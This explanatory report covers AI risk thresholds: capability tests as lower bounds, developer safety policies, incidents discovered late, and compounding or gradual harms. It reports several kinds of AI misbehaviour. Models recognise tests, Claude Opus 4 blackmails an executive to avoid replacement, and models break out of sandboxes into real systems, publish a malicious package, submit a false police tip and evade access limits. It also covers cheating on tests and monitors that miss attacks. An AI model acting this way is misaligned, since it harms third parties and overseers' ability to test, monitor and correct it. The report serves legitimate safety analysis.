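The company is afraid of thieves, so it moves the project to a guarded site and stops publishing its research. B's analysts think a bid for dominance would involve these steps 90 percent of the time and a commercial project 40 percent of the time, so their estimate rises to 20 percent. Then A's defense ministry signs a contract to use the finished model. The analysts consider this four times as likely if the project is a bid for dominance as if it is commercial, so their estimate rises to 50 percent.

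Suppose B would lose 100 by falling decisively behind and 30 by sabotaging A, including the risk of retaliation. If sabotage is certain to work, B gains from it once B's estimate of the chance of falling decisively behind passes 30 percent. A therefore crossed B's red line when the defense ministry signed the contract. Nobody in A noticed, because they saw the contract as a routine purchase.

B secretly corrupts the training data. A discovers this and concludes that B is trying to cripple its leading company. A's government takes over the project, puts it under military guard and pays for a much larger training run. B's suspicion has come true, largely because B acted on it. The new site is much harder to hack, so B's generals start to discuss using missiles.

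Advance notice would help, but A could lie. Suppose A would announce the size and purpose of a commercial project 90 percent of the time, and would issue the same notice as cover for a bid for dominance 60 percent of the time. A notice would lower B's estimate of the chance of a bid for dominance from 50 to 40 percent, which is still high enough for B to attack. Inspectors would be harder to deceive. If they would clear 95 percent of commercial projects and 20 percent of bids for dominance, a clean report would lower the estimate from 50 to 17 percent, and B would not attack.

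| Step | Advance notice | Inspection | Hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training run begins | B expects the jump in size | Inspectors check the number of chips and what the company is training | B can ask what the run is for |
| The company moves to a guarded site | A explains the move beforehand | Inspectors keep their access, so the move looks less suspicious | B can say that the secrecy worries it |
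| The defense ministry signs a contract | A announces the contract and its limits | A clean report keeps B from attacking | B can warn A before the contract takes effect |
| A discovers the sabotage | A can announce its defensive measures in advance | Inspectors can help to find out what happened | Leaders can agree to limit their response |

Inspection has drawbacks too. In this example, inspectors would wrongly clear one in five bids for dominance, and B would relax when it shouldn't. B could also learn from their visits how to sabotage the site, so A might refuse to let them in. MAIM makes this problem worse because it requires each side to remain able to sabotage the other.

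A hotline would help most before the sabotage, when B could still tell A that the contract would cross its red line. Evidence from simulations is modestly encouraging. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, letting the players communicate cut the share of games that ended in war from 65 to 42.5 percent.

After the sabotage, B would have every reason to deny it over the hotline, and A would have little reason to believe the denial, even if it were true. If AI agents belonging to a company in B broke into A's data center unprompted, as in the Hugging Face hack, B's leaders might know nothing about it. The break-in would still look deliberate to A, as the accidents in Payne's games did to the other side.

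## Underestimated capabilities: tests, forecasts and developers' own thresholds

Inspectors and hotlines can reassure a rival only if somebody knows what the AI system can do. The developer is usually in the best position to know, and it finds out mainly by testing. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, since the model may fail only because the tester used it badly.

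### Why a test gives a lower bound

A model that solves 35 of 100 hacking problems can solve at least those 35, unless it cheated. It might solve more with a bigger budget, clearer instructions or better tools, and an attacker would have months to look for these improvements. Developers know this. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, has compared companies' safety policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eliciting a model's full capabilities among the intentions that the policies share, but nobody can say when elicitation is complete.

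A model can perform much better just by using more tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had seven models attack simulated computer networks. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 percent. The gains showed no sign of leveling off, and the attacker needed no extra skill to get them.

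Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it check its own work, can matter even more. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite its own scaffolding while the underlying model stayed the same. The agent's score on a test of repairing real software rose from 20 to 50 percent. A developer that had tested only the first version would have measured less than half the score the model could reach.

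A company that wants to act in time has to allow for such gains. Let *D* be the test score at which real harm becomes feasible, and *g* the largest factor by which later improvements could raise a score. The company's trigger *T* is low enough only if

*T* × *g* ≤ *D*, which means *T* ≤ *D*/*g*.

If harm becomes feasible at a score of 50, the trigger should be about 31 to allow for the larger budget, 20 to allow for the better scaffolding, and about 13 if both gains apply and multiply. The model that scored 35 would look safe with a trigger of 50, but it exceeds all three of these lower triggers. In practice the company knows neither *D* nor *g*, and a very low trigger would put costly safeguards on many harmless models.

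Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that answers written questions about viruses may be little help to an amateur in a real laboratory, and a model can raise its score by cheating. METR's automated monitoring caught many cases of cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). Overestimates don't predictably cancel out underestimates, so a company can't assume that its scores are about right on average.

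### Models that recognize tests

Better elicitation doesn't help much if a model behaves differently because it has noticed that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have rated the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

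Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) compared how Claude Opus 4 behaved when it said it was being tested and when it said the situation was real. The model ran email for an invented company and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Anthropic told it to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was being tested. Anthropic grouped the runs by what the model said, so some other difference between them could explain part of the gap. But Chupilkin's experiment, which set in advance whether testing was mentioned, found a shift in the same direction.

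A model might also do badly on tests on purpose. METR checked GPT-5 for this by having another AI read its reasoning, and concluded that it was unlikely. That check works only while models reason openly and honestly. Measuring ability has also become harder. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 METR tried and failed to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, could work on software tasks without help.

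Anthropic concedes much of this in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The limitations it lists include that its models may have stronger hidden abilities and may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

### Forecasts that came in too low

Safeguards take time to build, so a company also has to predict when it will need them. Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count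 the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

Todd had expected faster progress than most people but still greatly underestimated it. He predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

Company leaders erred in the other direction, slightly overestimating progress. Seeing models that nobody outside has seen probably helps them forecast. They also use their predictions to raise money, so some of their optimism may be salesmanship. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, because a company that expects a dangerous model too early will have its safeguards ready before it needs them. But a leader can foresee the general pace of progress and still not know what a particular model will do, as several companies found in the summer of 2026.

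Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which people predicted test scores for the end of 2025.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |

The mathematics forecast was almost exactly right, and models had passed Todd's end-of-2026 figure a year early. The largest error was in the forecast for hacking, the ability that caused most of the trouble in 2026. One test in one year is too little to show that dangerous abilities are especially hard to predict. Even a perfect forecast of test scores wouldn't settle the main question, which is what score corresponds to a catastrophe.

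### How a capability threshold works

Companies have tried to manage this uncertainty with capability thresholds. Under a typical policy, the company names a severe harm, such as a biological attack, and describes the ability a model would need to contribute seriously to it. The company tests new models for that ability before release and sometimes during training. If a model reaches the threshold before stronger safeguards are ready, the company delays the release or stops development.

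The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI therefore judges its own compliance with rules that it can change.

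The first prominent use of such a rule came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with what it calls AI Safety Level 3 protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes its pre-release tests. Anthropic had not established that the model could seriously help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. But it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. These safeguards made the model harder to steal and blocked a narrow range of questions about weapons.

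This reverses the burden of proof. Under an ordinary trigger, the company acts when a test shows danger. Under a precautionary one, it acts unless the tests show safety, which makes more sense if tests give only a lower bound. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and that the company's tests would detect a dangerous model 70 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

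(0.2 × 0.3)/(0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7 percent.

An ordinary trigger would not respond to that 7 percent. A precautionary trigger is worth using if the safeguards work and cost less than 7 percent of the harm they would prevent.

Precaution has since spread. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025). In August 2026, Anthropic said it was acting as though its models had crossed a further threshold for chemical and biological weapons, according to a news item on Webull, a share-trading platform.

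However, these precautions required companies to sacrifice fairly little. A company that blocks questions about viruses loses few customers, and it already has commercial reasons to protect its models from theft. Companies would find it much harder to stop development on a mere suspicion.

### AI research ability, and rivals without safeguards

The ability to do AI research is the hardest case. A model that speeds up the building of its successors could lead a company to cross its other thresholds before anyone has finished testing. The company can't prevent this by blocking a small set of questions, because the dangerous use is its own daily work. All three leading developers have a threshold for this ability and have said what they might do if competitors are less careful.

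| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Threshold for AI research | In 2025, full automation of an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic has since changed the threshold, most recently by August 2026 | High: like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research | One level for substantially faster AI progress, another for fully automating a research team's work |
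| If rivals lack safeguards | In February 2026 it dropped a promise to pause on its own. It may still delay if it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | It may lower its requirements, after confirming that the risk has changed and saying so publicly, but will stay more protective than the rival | Its safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

A developer can follow its own rule and still recognize a crossing late. For example, one of OpenAI's signs of the Critical level is that a major improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace holds for several months. If OpenAI needed three months to confirm the pace, it would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before the rule applied. The framework also gives an earlier sign, an AI agent that does research better than people, but that is harder to define.

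Google DeepMind's latest published result, in the report accompanying Gemini 4 Argon, lists both AI research levels as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch estimates a chance of about 31 percent that Google DeepMind will report a crossing before the end of 2027. The chance of a crossing is presumably higher, because a company can cross a level without reporting it.

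The clauses about rivals are reasonable for some dangers but not for others. If a competitor has released a model that helps amateurs make viruses, an amateur whom OpenAI refuses can use the competitor's model instead, so OpenAI's safeguard protects few people. With loss of control, however, a rival's misaligned system doesn't make OpenAI's own system any safer. If each system carries an independent 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the combined risk is 9.75 percent. A company that relaxed its safeguards against loss of control because a rival had none would increase the total risk.

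OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage from a single adjustment, but several companies with similar clauses could each relax their safeguards a little in turn. Laws might slow this down. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company assesses risks under a California law and the European Union's AI Act. Large developers can still loosen their safety rules under the California law, but they must publish those rules and explain any important change within 30 days.

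### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Since a developer judges its own models, outsiders need a way to check its judgment. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and METR has reviewed several of the company's arguments.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Webull, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the more cautious rating after the year's incidents.

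Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's answer on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the report's public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

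METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on the model's limited ability, which may not last. Tests tend to exaggerate how limited a model's abilities are, and those limits disappear as models improve. If safety depended mostly on the safeguards and training instead, a more capable model might still be safe.

The review was also fairly brief. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Two weeks later METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time on AI research and with much better access. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

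This is the closest publicly known case to a company crossing its own threshold without noticing. An early-warning threshold is meant to be below the dangerous level, so crossing it unnoticed is not a disaster. But almost four months later, the company and outside experts had looked at the same models and were still unsure whether those models had crossed it.

Better access didn't settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still give its overall conclusions, but rival companies and governments must take them largely on trust. An agreement between competitors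 would face the same difficulty, since the facts that would show whether a company is near the threshold are also the ones it most wants to keep from its rivals.

### Incidents found months later

In the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a hacking test broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to look for the answers. Willison (2026) reports that the news prompted Anthropic to check its own logs. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The earliest was in April, months before the search.

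The search missed some runs. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found nothing else as serious.

In all four incidents, the model had no internet access according to the prompt, but a configuration error had given it access. In the worst one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable.

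People usually worry that a model that recognizes tests will behave well only while someone is watching. In this case, a model behaved badly while its output kept describing the real world as a test. Developers therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming it always makes a model look safer.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It revised that view in September and now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The auditors had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution. When they later built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent.

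The UK's AISI found similar behavior when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testers should be able to find a failure this common easily, but only if they think to create the conditions in which it occurs.

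On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases, mostly less dramatic. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around paywalls and access tokens, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic called most of the behavior "persistence", in which a model that can't finish a task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

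The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had asked to invent and perform example tasks on random webpages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched a description. Its instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms. The tip ended up as spam and never reached a detective. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

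| What a model did | When | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| The first of the other three break-ins | April 2026 | Late July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 |

Optimists can point out that these accidents were small and that the company found and published them itself. In the four break-ins, each model worked alone on its assigned task, and none tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic has also improved its defenses. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it published in August, describes a program that watches tests as they run, blocks a model that tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, and alerts a person. When Anthropic replayed the incidents, its new live monitors caught them reliably.

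Another of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the attack would have no real consequences. METR relied on the same kind of check for GPT-5.

These delays would matter more if the event were worse. If the score of a developer's best model on some measure of ability doubled every four months, it would rise by half in the 72 days Anthropic took to find the false tip, and more than triple in the seven months it took to find the January break-in. By the time the developer learned that an old model had crossed a line, it might already be using much more capable ones. Even companies that want to turn back may then keep racing, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do when they discover a crossing too late.

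### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

Developers have nevertheless stopped several times, which is the best evidence that restraint is possible under competition. OpenAI did so most often in 2026.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained for very long tasks. Staff who used it internally saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests.

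On 7 August OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of Astra, an unreleased model, after internal tests showed large advances in coding and hacking. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face hack and to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

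A second pause followed a month later, from 20 September to 1 October, when OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September Reuters reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

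These decisions put OpenAI at a disadvantage while its rivals kept working. Anthropic did not join the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its own guardrails prevented the misbehavior that might make a pause necessary. Within ten weeks Anthropic had disclosed the January break-in and the false police tip, which makes that argument look overconfident.

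Whether OpenAI stopped in time depends on the case.

| What prompted OpenAI to act | How far the danger had gone |
|---|---|
| Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking | OpenAI had not released the model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra failed alignment tests | OpenAI had not released the model |
| The long-running model misbehaved | Staff were already using it |
| A research model got online | It had already left its intended limits |
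| A model hacked Hugging Face | It had already broken into another company |

The first two cases are successes for testing. OpenAI acted on Astra while the evidence was still preliminary, as a precautionary trigger requires, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra even though that meant missing a planned release. In the other three cases, OpenAI learned of the problem from something the model had done. The September case is especially awkward because it came only a month after OpenAI announced stronger protections for its research systems.

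All five cases also concern behavior or abilities that somebody noticed, so we can't tell from them what share of dangers OpenAI catches. The successes came where tests are most developed. Hacking tests produce clear results, since a model either gets into a system or doesn't. Whether AI has sped up research enough to cross a threshold is much less clear, as METR and Anthropic found, and OpenAI has not announced a pause for that reason.

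OpenAI has since tried to catch problems earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety argument before continuing a major training run. Ideally these documents would be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, but the paper treats that as an aspiration, partly because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of ability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out protections for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that training now takes place offline, that a job stops automatically if monitors detect a model online, and that OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

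A switch that takes 35 seconds is fast enough for almost any accident that someone has noticed. But Anthropic took 72 days to notice a false statement to the police, and a faster switch would not have shortened that delay.

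## Small harms that add up or compound

Tests, monitors and pauses deal with one model or one incident at a time. If the danger comes from the total, a catastrophe can happen even when every company passes every review, for example if electricity companies each hand a little more of their grid to AI agents. Small dangers can build up because separate risks add together, because one harm makes the next more likely, or because people relax their standards when nothing goes wrong.

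### Separate risks that add together

Suppose companies release 500 AI models, and each release carries a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them causes a disaster is 0.999^500, or about 61 percent. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 39 percent, even though each release looked like a reasonable risk.

If five companies make 100 releases each, each company runs a risk of only about 9.5 percent, and none of them has a reason to calculate the combined risk. To keep the combined risk below 1 percent, they would have to keep the risk of each release to about 1 in 50,000. Nobody could confirm from the record that they had succeeded, because by the rule of three it would take about 150,000 releases without a disaster to show that the risk was that low.

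The 39 percent figure assumes that AI releases are independent, but they probably aren't, because companies use similar training methods and tests. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a safety method they all rely on has a hidden flaw. If it does, each release has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and if it doesn't, the releases are safe. The average risk per release is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of at least one disaster is only about 1 percent. The expected number of disasters is 0.5 in both cases, because there is a 1 percent chance of a flaw that would cause about 50 disasters if nobody stopped.

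This kind of correlation is helpful if a single disaster would be final, but less clearly so if people could survive several. It also makes a clean record more informative. If the shared method were flawed, 50 releases would pass without a disaster only about 0.5 percent of the time, so 50 releases without one would nearly rule out the flaw. A clean record is no longer reassuring if disasters take years to appear, which is the legacy-of-the-past problem.

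### Harms that make the next one likelier

Risks compound when each step weakens the safeguards that would have contained harm from the next. For example, a company that lets its human operators go makes every later fault harder to repair. Suppose the first release carries a 0.1 percent risk, as before, but each release makes the next 1 percent riskier, so the second carries a 0.101 percent risk. The table compares this with a constant risk and with a case where people learn from each release and make the next 1 percent safer.

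| Releases so far | Chance of disaster if the risk is constant | If each release makes the next 1% riskier | If each release makes the next 1% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 16% | 6% |
| 200 | 18% | 47% | 8% |
| 300 | 26% | 85% | 9% |
| 500 | 39% | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |

A tiny difference in feedback determines whether disaster is almost certain or fairly unlikely. In the last column, the total chance of disaster never reaches 10 percent, however many models the companies release. But companies can't tell from the early record which column describes the real world, because the chance of no disaster in the first 50 releases is about 95 percent if the risk is constant, 94 percent if it is growing and 96 percent if it is shrinking. They would have to study the feedback directly, for example by checking whether they can still run a service without AI.

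### Standards that slip because nothing went wrong

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through the O-rings, rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Thiokol managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

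The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident because it looked like a case of managers knowingly breaking the rules. In the archives, she found that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and had followed it consistently. When seals came back damaged, engineers worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it, and the shuttle kept returning safely. NASA gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*.

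In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman describes how officials treated partial damage as evidence of a safety margin. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode at all. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

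Standards for the main engine's turbine blades slipped one step at a time:

1. NASA seems to have started with a rule that two sample engines must each run for twice the permitted time without failing.
2. It then applied the rule to individual parts, because it kept replacing them.
3. When cracks appeared in the blades, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which it had found the earliest ones. This removed the margin of two.
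4. Finally, it counted only a completely broken blade as a failure. By that definition, no engine had ever failed.

Feynman conceded that inspections might catch cracks before they became dangerous, but doubted that anyone understood the cracks well enough to be sure.

The slippage can be large even if each decision is small. If a team accepts 10 percent more damage after each successful flight, it will accept almost seven times the original amount after 20 flights. Nobody has to approve a sevenfold increase, because each review starts from what the last one allowed. This differs from the compounding in the table because the amount of damage people tolerate grows, while the danger of a given amount stays the same.

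NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least one would have been about 0.1 percent if the managers' estimate was right, and 74 percent if the engineers' was. The second loss, of Columbia in 2003, began when foam insulation struck a wing, and the investigators' findings were similar to those on Challenger.

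The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea to AI. Willison (2025) connects Rehberger's essay to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a text to hijack the AI system that reads it. As long as no such attack causes a famous disaster, people see little reason to worry about giving vulnerable systems more access. This analogy is plausible, but it doesn't measure how standards have changed. The AI incidents of 2026 are also poor examples of normalization. Companies discovered several of them late, so nobody had reviewed and accepted the behavior, and the companies tightened their rules afterward. A company that loosens its rules because a rival has is responding to competition, which can happen even when everyone is frightened.

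A better sign of normalization would be a company that sees a warning, keeps going, and later cites the lack of harm as its reason for accepting more such warnings. AI developers do have one advantage over NASA, because they can watch much of what a model does as it happens, while the shuttle's engineers couldn't monitor the seals during a flight.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

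Kasirzadeh illustrates the second path with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have ruined public debate, household devices have become tools for hackers, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust each other can't organize a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

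If a healthier society could have recovered from the same cyberattack, the catastrophe threshold was crossed earlier, when society became too fragile to withstand an attack of that size. That crossing would go unnoticed, since nothing dramatic need have happened that day and people in that world would probably blame the cyberattack. The threshold would also move, since people could retreat from it by repairing their institutions before the attack.

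Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread worldwide, but not why survivors could never rebuild. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity a strength because it is realistic and directs attention to the warning signs regulators should monitor. That is a good reason to do the research, but regulators can't yet use the hypothesis to decide when to intervene.

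### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower danger that needs no final shock. They argue that people could lose control of their own societies even if no AI system ever tried to take power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
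2. People influence these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. These systems already reward some harmful behavior, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
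5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

The second step is the most original. Workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. A ruler who needs people has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as evidence of what happens when this need weakens, since such states tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison supports the third step only in part, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

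The sixth step is harder to establish. If AI systems reliably obeyed their owners, a few people might gain enormous power while everyone else lost theirs. That would be terrible, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could lose power too, because AI systems would work too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to supervise closely.

Competition pushes companies and states to hand decisions over to AI. A company that requires human approval for each decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human administrators may fall behind a rival that has automated. Each handover is sub-threshold competition, since no single one looks dangerous. Safety tests wouldn't help much, because every model could be doing exactly what its user asked. The economy might even boom while people lost influence over it, so the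 usual measures of success would look reassuring.

### Would people notice and correct it?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another, as when governments tax AI profits and share them out or voters replace governments, may just move the problem. If citizens live on state payments instead of paying taxes, they depend more on a state that needs them less. In a later essay, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit compares the usual conversation to a shell game. People expect the state to rescue the economy, culture to rescue the state, and the economy or the state to rescue culture, though all three depend less on humans than before.

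The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios, people watch passively as their position declines. Jedlička thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. The skilled professionals threatened by AI may be better at organizing than earlier workers were. The European Union, with its strong worker protections, might also absorb the shock better than the United States.

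Jedlička is right that a scenario without resistance is incomplete. It includes the table's column in which risk grows but omits the one in which people learn. But resistance can fail, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Violent conflict over AI could itself be a disaster. On differences between countries, Kulveit and colleagues had already warned that if some states gave up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least influence. Careful countries would then face pressure to copy those economies.

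Another objection is that visible harm prompts correction. The pauses and stricter rules of 2026 support this, since companies adopted them after models had broken into real systems. Kulveit and colleagues reply that society took decades to recognize the dangers of spam, online radicalization and addictive social media, and that AI may bring new dangers faster than people can learn to handle them. Their best answer is that gradual disempowerment might never produce an incident to investigate, but this makes the theory hard to test, because it can fit both the presence and the absence of visible trouble.

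Some researchers expect well-aligned AI systems to solve the problem for us. Kulveit's essay argues in response that a company or government will probably have built those systems, and that weaker AI will already have changed what such institutions want. An AI system that faithfully serves a ministry won't necessarily defend citizens the ministry no longer needs.

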